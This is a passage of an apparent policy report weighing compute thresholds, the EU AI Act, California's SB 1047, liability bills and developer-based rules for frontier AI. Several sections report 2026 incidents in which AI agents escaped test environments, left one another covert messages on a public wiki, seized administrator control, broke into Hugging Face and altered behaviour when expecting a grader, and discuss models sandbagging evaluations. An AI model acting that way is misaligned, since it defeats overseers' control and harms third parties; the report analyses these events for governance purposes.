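The rise in bites counts against both the ban and the kind of duty that critics want instead, because the same Act also made it a crime for anyone to let a dog get dangerously out of control in public. To prevent bites, someone has to enforce that duty before a dog bites.

### Why some rules aged better than others

The gene-splicing guidelines have held up best, while the dog ban has held up worst as a way to reduce bites. One difference is that officials could loosen the guidelines more easily. NIH could relax them without a vote in Congress. British ministers can add a type of dog to the banned list by order, as they did with the XL Bully in 2023, but Parliament would have to amend the Act to remove the pit bull. Few politicians would want to propose that, because they would feel responsible for the next child a pit bull injured, and newspapers would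 report the injury.

Frequent revision is not enough, though. American nuclear regulators kept revising their rules, and the builders of half-finished plants paid to tear out completed work. A regulator that learns something new can apply it to the next project and leave current ones alone unless the danger is serious. Germany had the opposite problem. Its politicians made a decision within weeks, and it became very difficult to reverse once operators began dismantling their reactors.

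Rules also work better when they have a measurable target and someone has to act on the result. The FDA can require a trial to check whether a drug works. Hospitals counted dog bites for decades, and the figures gave Parliament good reason to reconsider Britain's ban on certain breeds, but the Dangerous Dogs Act didn't require it to. If the ban had been set to expire after ten years unless bites fell, members of Parliament would at least have had to defend it.

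Expertise made less difference than one might expect. The FDA, NIH and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission all employed specialists, but their results were very different. Specialists are more likely to notice that a fear was mistaken, but regulators are blamed for approving a harmful drug or an unsafe reactor, and usually not for delaying a good drug or a safe reactor. NIH was unusual because it funded the research it regulated and wanted it to succeed.

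### How far the precedents apply to AI

Gene splicing is the closest precedent for uncontrollable AI. Scientists raised the alarm before anyone had been hurt, and the danger was that something might escape and spread by itself. But biologists could learn from experiments at low risk by weakening their bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory. AI developers rely on closed test environments for the same purpose, but agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from such environments in 2026.

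The biologists were also a small community with one main source of money, whereas AI companies compete for customers across several countries and none depends on a government grant. A voluntary pause that 150 biologists could agree on would be much harder to arrange among these companies, which supports the argument that only a law would hold them all back. But such a law might be harder to relax than a set of grant conditions.

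The effect of changing a rule also depends on how quickly the technology is built. By the mid-1970s an American reactor took at least eight years to build, and most took 10 to 15, so changing the rules during construction was ruinous. Companies release new AI models every few months, so a regulator could apply each new rule only to the next model. But a fixed list, like the one of banned dogs, would go out of date sooner for AI.

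None of the four cases tests the argument from irreversible harm, because a meltdown, a harmful drug or a dangerous dog leaves people alive to change the rules. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction can accept every downside in these examples and still want a ban. The examples are more useful for laws on the kind of incident that occurred in 2026, because people survive such incidents and can count them.

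People also choose their examples to suit their case. Critics of AI regulation often cite nuclear reactors but rarely mention the earthquake risks that early designers ignored. Supporters of a ban cite the approval of medicines but not the new drugs that Peltzman argued it prevented. This section's choice of four technologies that frightened people into making rules is also biased, because it leaves out warnings that governments were slow to act on. Britain, for example, regulated asbestos dust in factories in 1931 but did not ban the last type still in use until 1999.

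## Rules triggered by what a model can do

A capability-based rule applies before any harm occurs, as Britain's ban on certain types of dog does. A developer's duties can begin before it releases a model, whatever people later use the model for.

The argument for such a rule is that the danger comes from what a model can do. An agent must be able to find and exploit software flaws to break into another company's network, and it must be able to mislead the people watching it to hide what it is doing. Models acquire these abilities in training, whether or not the developer intends it, and users can do little about them. A model may be able to escape while it is still being tested, before it has any customers or approved use. If the developer then publishes it for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy.

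Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose model-based triggers but accept much of this argument. They expect that if a model becomes deceptive or develops aims that differ from its developer's, this will happen during training, and that users will generally be unable to detect it. They also point out that regulating how people use AI makes little sense when the system itself might blackmail or defraud its user.

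Whether a model causes harm depends on its circumstances as well as its abilities. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after OpenAI had given them impossible tasks and turned off some safeguards. Ability tests can identify models that could do serious damage, but they can't identify the circumstances in which those models will do it.

### Counting operations or testing for danger

Lawmakers can look for dangerous models by using training compute as a stand-in for ability, or by relying on direct tests of particular abilities, such as hacking or evading shutdown.

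A developer can estimate training compute from its hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula C = N × L × H × U. N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is each chip's peak number of operations per second, and U is the share of that peak the developer achieves. A developer running 10,000 chips at half their peak of 989 trillion operations per second would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days and 10^26 in about 234.

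For many language models, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the number of operations needed for training, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The great advantage of counting operations is that a developer can estimate the total before training begins, because it has to reserve its chips in advance. A direct test measures the ability itself, but it can only be run once a model exists. When Toner and Fist held workshops for CSET on regulating frontier AI, there was no agreed set of tests for dangerous abilities, and they thought it too early to write one into law. They suggested that developers first report the tests they were already running, which regulators could later turn into requirements.

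### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act uses both methods. It places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed other parts of it, but the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still includes this figure.

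A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is unusually weak for the compute used to train it, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model harmless. This is consistent with a rule based on ability, because a model keeps its abilities if someone switches off its safeguards.

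The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. According to *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the Act, the Commission should decide by an overall assessment of criteria such as the quality or size of the training data. In its answers to questions about AI agents, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A model built to act alone for days could therefore come under the rules even if it was trained with little compute.

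The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the extra duties. Developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Commission says include loss of control over the model. They must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and the computers it runs on.

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, makes loss of control one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must consider what a model can do by itself, whether it tends to deceive people or resist changes to its goals, and which tools it can access. They must also decide how much risk is acceptable and hold back any model that exceeds that level. But each company proposes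 its own level, so two signatories could make different decisions about equally capable models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

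The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, so a large part of the first round concerned copyright.

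The Office was soon dealing with escaped agents as well. Four security researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). A Commission spokesman confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about this, but would not say when. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments to test the most advanced models, so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it.

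In October the Office opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented as the first real test of the rules. The inquiry may fail if the Act doesn't cover these incidents, and lawyers disagree about whether it does, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

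A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, predicts legal battles over this broad reading. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the reading is correct. The inquiry is at an early stage, because requests for information come before formal proceedings. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the models itself.

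### California's Senate Bill 1047

California's legislature passed a capability-based rule in 2024, a year before the EU's duties took effect. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing power to train. Legislators added the cost condition after critics warned that compute would get cheaper and the law would come to cover ordinary models as well as frontier ones.

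Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The developer would also have had a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid such harms. If it broke that duty and a critical harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages.

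Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to regulating models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

That same month, OpenAI had released early versions of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and of a much smaller companion, o1-mini. The smaller model was a good example of his point. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

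Newsom also complained that the bill did not take into account whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model. This objection is sensible if the worry is biased hiring or a wrong diagnosis, but much weaker if the worry is loss of control, because a model can escape from a test where it makes no decisions about anyone.

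His third complaint was that the bill would be hard to adapt and did not rest on enough evidence about how AI was developing. He asked a group of scholars for advice, and their report only partly supported his veto. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It recommends that officials be able to change the number and also replace the measure itself when it stops working. California's later law, Senate Bill 53, kept a compute threshold and added a test of the company's size.

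### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation developers need to produce the same ability. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, or falling almost threefold each year. The estimate is uncertain, so we should try a faster rate too. The table starts with an ability that takes 10^26 operations today.

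| Years from now | Compute needed if it falls threefold a year | Compute needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At either rate, a developer could build a model with this ability a year from now without reaching California's threshold. Staying below the EU's threshold would become possible after about two years and one month at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one. At the faster rate, the training compute needed would fall below 10^23 in less than four years, and the Commission does not normally treat a model below that level as general-purpose.

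The amendment that added a cost condition to Senate Bill 1047 kept ordinary models out of the bill, but it would also have exempted dangerous ones sooner. If training a model costs $100 million today and the compute needed falls threefold a year, training an equally capable one will cost about $3.7 million in three years, even if chips get no cheaper.

How well a fixed compute threshold works depends on its purpose. Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier AI": models at or beyond the current cutting edge, and models above a certain level of risk. A threshold meant to give early warning of new abilities needs to cover only the cutting edge, where developers will probably keep using enormous amounts of compute. Controlling every model that can, say, hack into a power grid also requires covering cheaper models with the same ability, and a fixed threshold will miss more of them each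 year.

The EU's capability test has a similar problem. The Commission compares each model with the most advanced ones and expects that standard to rise, so a model as capable as today's best could fall outside the class in a few years, even though it would be just as able to escape.

### What training compute leaves out

Training compute also doesn't measure abilities a model gains after training. Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they have more time to reason, so a model that is harmless with little reasoning time can be dangerous with more. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that the EU's threshold may not account for this source of ability unless regulators interpret the words "computation used for its training" quite broadly. He also notes that the Act classifies models, while much of the risk may come from the systems and agents people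 build around them.

The total is also harder to define than it appears from the formula. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text or other material that another model produced. The European Commission counts the compute used to produce this data unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

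But when a developer passes a "parent" model's abilities on to a smaller one, a technique called distillation, the Commission does not count the parent's training toward the smaller model's total. Suppose the parent took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, the smaller model took 4 × 10^24, and generating its training data took another 10^24. The smaller model's total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, although the model may have much of the parent's ability. A developer that never puts the parent on the market might avoid the systemic-risk duties for both.

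Honest estimates can also fall on either side of the threshold. The Commission allows an error of 30%, so a developer could report 9 × 10^24 operations for a training run that took 1.1 × 10^25. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise several harder cases. A developer may restart a failed run from an earlier point and have to decide whether to count the lost work. A model may keep learning after release, so its training never ends. Or a regulated model may discover a more efficient design, which its developer uses to build a powerful successor below the threshold.

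A compute threshold may also miss large numbers of small models, because it treats each one separately. Nor does it account for how many copies of a model a developer runs, since training compute is the same for one copy or ten thousand. Nobody knows whether a hundred small models working together are safer than one large one, but the July break-in is a warning, because the agents shared logins and divided up the work.

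Companies would have reason to exploit these gaps if the duties were expensive. Toner and Fist compare the problem to a US rule that makes banks report cash transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large transactions into smaller ones.

### Why direct tests can mislead

Testing for dangerous abilities avoids relying on a stand-in for them, but while a test can show that a model has an ability, it can't show that the model lacks one. An agent that fails to break into a practice network may lack the skill, or it may have needed more time, better tools or a clearer request.

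The model may also have held back during testing. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, said it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The July agents changed their behaviour because they expected a grader to check it. If a model recognised a test of its hacking skill and deliberately did badly, a rule triggered by the result would miss a model the law was meant to cover.

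Developers may also prefer not to know whether a model has dangerous abilities. If finding them brings expensive duties, a company can avoid those duties by testing less or by running an easy test. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public relies on the large developers for most of what it knows about their models. They add that some dangerous properties are likely to emerge midway through training, when they are hardest to measure.

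### Using compute as a first filter

Defenders of capability-based rules reply that compute should determine only which developers have to run tests, and the results should determine what happens next. A company above the compute threshold would have to look for dangerous abilities whether or not it expected to find any. Outside testers could make it harder for the company to choose an easy test. A model could still hide its abilities under both measures, though testers can make this harder by giving it realistic tasks.

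A crude filter is also acceptable if the first duties it triggers are light. Toner and Fist propose a register in which developers would tell the government how much compute a model took, how it performed in tests and how they manage its risks. If a harmless model were wrongly included, its developer would have to do some paperwork. They also suggest that a law could cover many companies and exempt those that behave responsibly. American copyright law gives this kind of exemption to websites that remove infringing material when its owner complains.

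Defenders' best argument for compute thresholds is that new abilities are likely to appear first in models trained with enormous amounts of compute. If the compute needed to reproduce an ability falls threefold each year, regulators would have about two years to study one that first appeared at 10^26 operations before anyone could reproduce it below the EU's threshold of 10^25. That time would be valuable if they used it to strengthen the defences of hospitals and banks, but the rule would not stop developers from later building models with the same ability using less compute.

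Regulators can also change the threshold, and the AI Act requires the Commission to do so when necessary. The threshold should fall as the same abilities come to require less training compute, but it should also rise as developers use more, so that officials don't waste time on models far behind the frontier. The EU can partly avoid this conflict by raising the threshold and designating dangerous models below it individually, but the AI Office would need enough specialists to notice them. Caputo suggests also watching other inputs, including data and the compute that models use when they run.

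### Before and after the break-in at Hugging Face

Most of the agents in the July break-in ran on an unreleased research model, which is a hard case for the EU's rules. Article 55 of the Act, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, covers risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of its first large training run. So if the research model took more than 10^25 operations to train, OpenAI should have notified the Commission before training it, assessed the risk of losing control and secured its own computers.

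But all this holds only if the Act covered a model that was never for sale. The European Commission treats internal use as putting a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A hacking test inside OpenAI does not obviously meet either condition. On the Commission official's reading, the rules began to apply only when the agents got out, so any duty meant to keep them in took effect too late.

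Senate Bill 1047 would have done better on this point because its duties began before training, whatever the developer planned to do with the model. If the research model had met both thresholds, OpenAI would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. A plan that required staff to stop any test in which agents set up their own communications might have prevented the break-in, but a general promise to monitor risks would probably have changed nothing.

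The agents escaped from a test for dangerous abilities, so a duty to run such tests could have made an escape more likely. Regulators would probably want safeguards switched off too, to see a model's full ability. A law that requires these tests also needs to set standards for the environments in which developers run them.

After the break-in, the main duty would have been to report it. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Senate Bill 1047 would have allowed 72 hours for incidents that increased the risk of a critical harm, including those in which a model acted without a user's request. Both deadlines are counted from when the developer learns of the incident, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July.

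A report in May on the messages OpenAI's agents were leaving for one another might have been more useful, but a few unauthorised messages would probably not have counted as a serious incident under either law.

The Commission's most drastic power, ordering a recall, would have had little effect even if it had been available in July. A recall could have taken GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other agents, away from European customers, but the research model had no customers.

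## Rules aimed at outputs and uses

An output-based rule lets developers train any model they like and applies only when a model produces something harmful.

New York City's chatbot for small businesses shows why regulating outputs and uses is attractive. It wrongly told owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and fire employees who reported sexual harassment, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. The same model could have suggested café names without hurting anyone. The danger came from using it to give legal advice, and counting the operations used to train it would not have revealed that danger.

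The law also already deals with most of the harms. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose use-based triggers for frontier AI, point out that identity fraud is already illegal. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that the common law, which judges build up case by case, is "flexible and adaptable enough" to deal with new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Under rules aimed at outputs and uses, developers can experiment without a licence, and regulators don't have to guess which designs will be dangerous.

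Josh Hawley, who chaired that hearing, is the best-known politician making a version of this argument. In an article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he summed it up as "You are responsible for the damage you cause." He also said he did not know whether AI threatened human existence. People who disagree about that threat can still agree that a company should pay for the damage if its AI agent wrecks a hospital's network.

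Proposals may differ on which company to hold responsible. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework that would leave oversight to existing agencies and would not hold developers responsible when someone else misuses their tools. Hawley wants both developers and users to pay if they are reckless.

### Banning an output

The simplest output-based rule forbids AI from producing a particular thing. In July 2026, EU legislators amended the AI Act to ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who have not consented, effective 2 December. A compute threshold would be useless here, because a small model on a home computer can make such images.

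The United States regulates publication instead. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. This approach works even if the software can't be traced, but no one can act until the image is published.

Disclosure and labeling requirements are a milder kind of rule. EU regulators can already fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions or to label AI-generated content properly, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

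Rules aimed at outputs and uses suit harms that people can describe in advance and recognise when they see them. Loss of control is harder to describe in advance, because the same command to delete a folder may be routine maintenance or sabotage, depending on what the people in charge wanted.

### Duties on high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act also puts duties on uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. It lists eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. The duties also apply to AI in products that already have to pass safety checks, such as medical devices.

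A company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. An employer that uses the system must assign competent people to watch it and must keep its logs. The requirement for a way to stop the system directly addresses loss of control, but it applies only to the listed uses. A general coding agent that deleted a company's files could fall outside it.

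These duties have not taken effect. Legislators postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, The National Law Review reported in July. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. This was partly because rules based on use require different tests for different products, such as a hiring tool and a heart monitor. If biased software rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the applicant can still rely on discrimination law, but these duties will not yet help them discover the bias.

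### Making someone pay afterwards

Under liability rules, a company chooses its own precautions and pays if they fail. In theory, a developer that expects to pay for a break-in will spend money to prevent one.

People harmed by an AI system can already sue for negligence. At a panel described in Keith's *Panel* (2026), Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, listed the usual requirements: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, and a recognised injury caused by that failure. He did not think an agent's autonomy would protect the company that made it. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), victims also have to show that the harm was foreseeable, which becomes easier with each publicised incident.

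Criminal law is a worse fit. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was written for human intruders and generally requires intent. A person who knowingly exploited a flaw to enter another organisation's systems would be committing a crime under the Act, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company could be liable when its agent broke in with no direct human instruction.

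Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop an offence. Without the words "had reason to know", a developer could avoid liability by never testing its agents' hacking skills.

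Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That would help a victim like Hugging Face, which was not using the agents that attacked it. In November, Crowell & Moring listed both bills among the proposals likely to occupy the new Congress.

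Companies can try to shift the cost to others. Axios points out that responsibility for an agent may be split among the firm that made the model, the cloud provider that runs it, the business that customised it and the user who gave it a task. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large provider whose new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability to others. It would also let courts divide damages among companies according to how much each contributed to the harm.

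In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes that private bodies, licensed by the government, certify developers that meet a high standard of care. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That protection would not apply to a case like the July break-in, which involved no customer.

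### Tigers, dogs and AI agents

Some lawyers favor strict liability for AI developers, which would spare victims from having to prove that a developer was careless. The law on animals provides a precedent. If a tiger mauls a visitor, its keeper traditionally has to pay even if he built a strong cage and locked it. The victim needs to show only that the keeper had the tiger and that it did the kind of harm that makes tigers dangerous.

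The traditional rule for domestic animals is more lenient. A dog's owner is liable only if he was careless or knew that this particular dog was unusually dangerous. Many American states have since made owners strictly liable for dog bites, but the older rule was based on what people could be expected to know. Everyone knows that tigers are dangerous, but an owner may have no warning about his dog until it attacks someone.

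Under the rule for wild animals, liability depends on the species, whatever the individual animal's character. In a 1957 English case, a small dog frightened a trained circus elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge thought this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, reaches a similar result through a related rule. People who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, are also strictly liable. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued that courts should treat the training and release of some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would do so by statute, but only when a frontier model causes catastrophic harm. A developer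 could not defend itself by saying that the model "acted on its own".

Three researchers at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, have borrowed more of the old animal law. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether anyone can answer for them, as Harvard Magazine explains:

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian, such as New York's chatbot | Fox, such as an open model that thousands of people have altered |
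| High risk | Pit bull, such as a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf, which medieval England set out to eliminate |

One strength of the comparison with tigers is that a tiger's intent is legally irrelevant, so a court could avoid arguing about whether an agent had a will of its own. Treating agents like tigers would also help victims when careful developers still fail. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the control of AI agents an unsolved problem, and if they are right, a victim may find it hard to prove what a reasonable developer would have done differently.

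The tiger comparison works less well for deciding which AI systems count as tigers, because AI systems don't have known habits the way a species does. The same model may write letters in one product and break into networks in another, depending on its tools and instructions. The Future of Life Institute handles this by limiting its bill to frontier models, but then someone has to define a frontier model, which brings back all the problems with compute thresholds. Identifying the keeper is also harder than with a tiger, since an AI agent may have four.

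The rule for dogs, which makes owners liable if they knew the animal was dangerous, might be enough in many cases. By the time of the break-in, OpenAI's agents had already left one another unauthorised messages and taken administrator control of a shared service, so the company could hardly claim to be surprised.

### Flaws that users cannot see

A hospital that buys an AI agent can restrict its access to patient records, but it has no practical way to find out whether the agent learned in training to deceive people.

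This objection is strong against duties that fall only on users but weaker against liability, because a court can look past the user to the developer. The product-liability bill from the Future of Life Institute would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Hawley also compared AI developers to manufacturers in 2025, when he and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act to classify AI systems as products. If parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car, he asked, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

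The flaw may still be hard to find. A broken wheel is easy to show a jury, but a model's tendency to cheat under pressure may appear only once in thousands of runs. The victim would need the developer's records to find it, which is one reason some lawyers prefer strict liability.

### Harm that money cannot repair

Courts could not compensate anyone after human extinction. They also cannot collect more than a company owns, which weakens the company's incentive to prevent even much smaller disasters.

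Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a risk that has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. On average, the risk costs the world $10 billion but the company only $1 billion, because the company can't lose more than it is worth. Fear of lawsuits would give it reason to spend only a tenth of what the danger justifies.

Weil proposes charging companies more for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If a break-in cost its victim $1 million, and the same conduct had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, a jury could add $100 million in punitive damages. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, while it still had the money. But the jury would need a probability that experts cannot agree on. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages far above nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional,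 and in this example they would be 100 times the compensation.

Compulsory insurance is another possibility. Keith reports that the October panel discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes the owners of nuclear reactors carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The fund now comes to about $16 billion. Insurers might inspect AI developers and charge careless ones more, but they would have little past data. The Price-Anderson Act also caps what the industry must pay, which leaves losses above the cap to the victims or the government.

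Compensation is a better remedy for the accidents that have happened so far than for an irreversible catastrophe. Liability by itself is therefore nearly useless to people who fear only such a catastrophe, but it may achieve most of what people who expect a long series of break-ins want.

### A job advertisement in Texas

Laws on use can also apply to many more people than laws on models, because far more people use AI than build it. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this with House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until mid-March 2025. Legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed bills with the same basic framework.

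The bill was meant to prevent discrimination by AI in areas such as jobs, loans, insurance and health care. Developers, distributors and business users would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system making decisions that could materially affect a consumer's access to these things. The problem was that "decision" covered small choices along the way as well as the final one.

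When an employer advertises a job on social media, the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, and people who never see it cannot apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the employer might plausibly have needed an impact assessment just to post it. It might also have needed one if it had used a chatbot to help write the job description. They fear that such paperwork would lead companies to avoid AI, or to let only senior managers decide how to use it, which would discourage employees from finding good uses on their own.

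They describe the employer in their example as a small business, but by their own account the bill exempted small businesses as users. Larger employers would have faced the problem. Regulating targeted job advertisements is also less absurd than it sounds, because an algorithm that shows engineering jobs mainly to men can exclude women before any manager reads an application. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes targeted job advertisements for this reason.

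Careful drafting can limit how far these rules reach. The EU exempts many systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, and it puts most of the work on the company that supplies the system. Texas dropped House Bill 1709 in favour of a narrower law, House Bill 149, which mainly forbids developing or using AI with intent to cause certain harms, including unlawful discrimination, so an employer can safely post a job under it. But a law that depends on intent would not cover an agent that broke into a company without anyone intending it.

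### What would have applied in July

Rules that ban certain outputs or impose duties on high-risk uses would have required almost nothing of OpenAI before the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents were taking a hacking test, not generating banned images or deciding who got a loan. Hacking tests are not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. House Bill 1709 would not have applied either, because the agents were not making decisions about consumers.

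The AI Agent Accountability Act would have given OpenAI a reason to be more careful without prescribing how. OpenAI could not have denied knowing that its agents might be able to hack, since it was measuring their ability to do so. A prosecutor would have asked whether its safeguards were reasonable, given that it had switched some of them off and restarted the tests after the agents took over a shared service. OpenAI could have replied that it had meant the agents to have no internet access and that testers need to see a model's full ability. A jury might have accepted this defense for the first escape.

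Afterwards, Hugging Face could have sought the cost of two weeks' work by its security team and any other damage. Several of the stricter proposals would not have helped it. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm wants strict liability for deaths and serious physical injuries. The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill covers only catastrophes. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure, but a court might not count a website for sharing AI models as such. The EU's new product-liability directive, which applies from December 2026, compensates individuals, not companies. Ohm's other proposal would have been more useful, because it would let people sue developers under the hacking law when an agent commits a cyberattack.

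Hugging Face would also have needed to know whom to sue, and it did not find out until four days after it announced the break-in. A developer that expects a large claim has a reason to keep quiet about what its agents have done. Liability would therefore work better alongside a separate duty to report incidents, with a penalty for failing to report that costs the developer more than the lawsuit would.

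## Rules aimed at developers

A developer-based rule applies to a company regardless of what its models can do or how its customers use them. In July 2025, Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House's science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, proposed that American law on frontier AI rely mainly on such rules. Legislators have since written laws and bills that combine criteria for the company with criteria for its models.

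### A threshold in dollars

Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted sample wording for a law that would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. A bank that spent $1 billion on fraud-detection software would not be covered, because that software does only one job. A new laboratory with a large enough research budget would be covered before it had trained a model.

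The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and lawmakers could pick another sum or count only spending on computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any such figure to need updating less often than a technical threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. Legislators who are not engineers can also understand a budget more easily than a training method.

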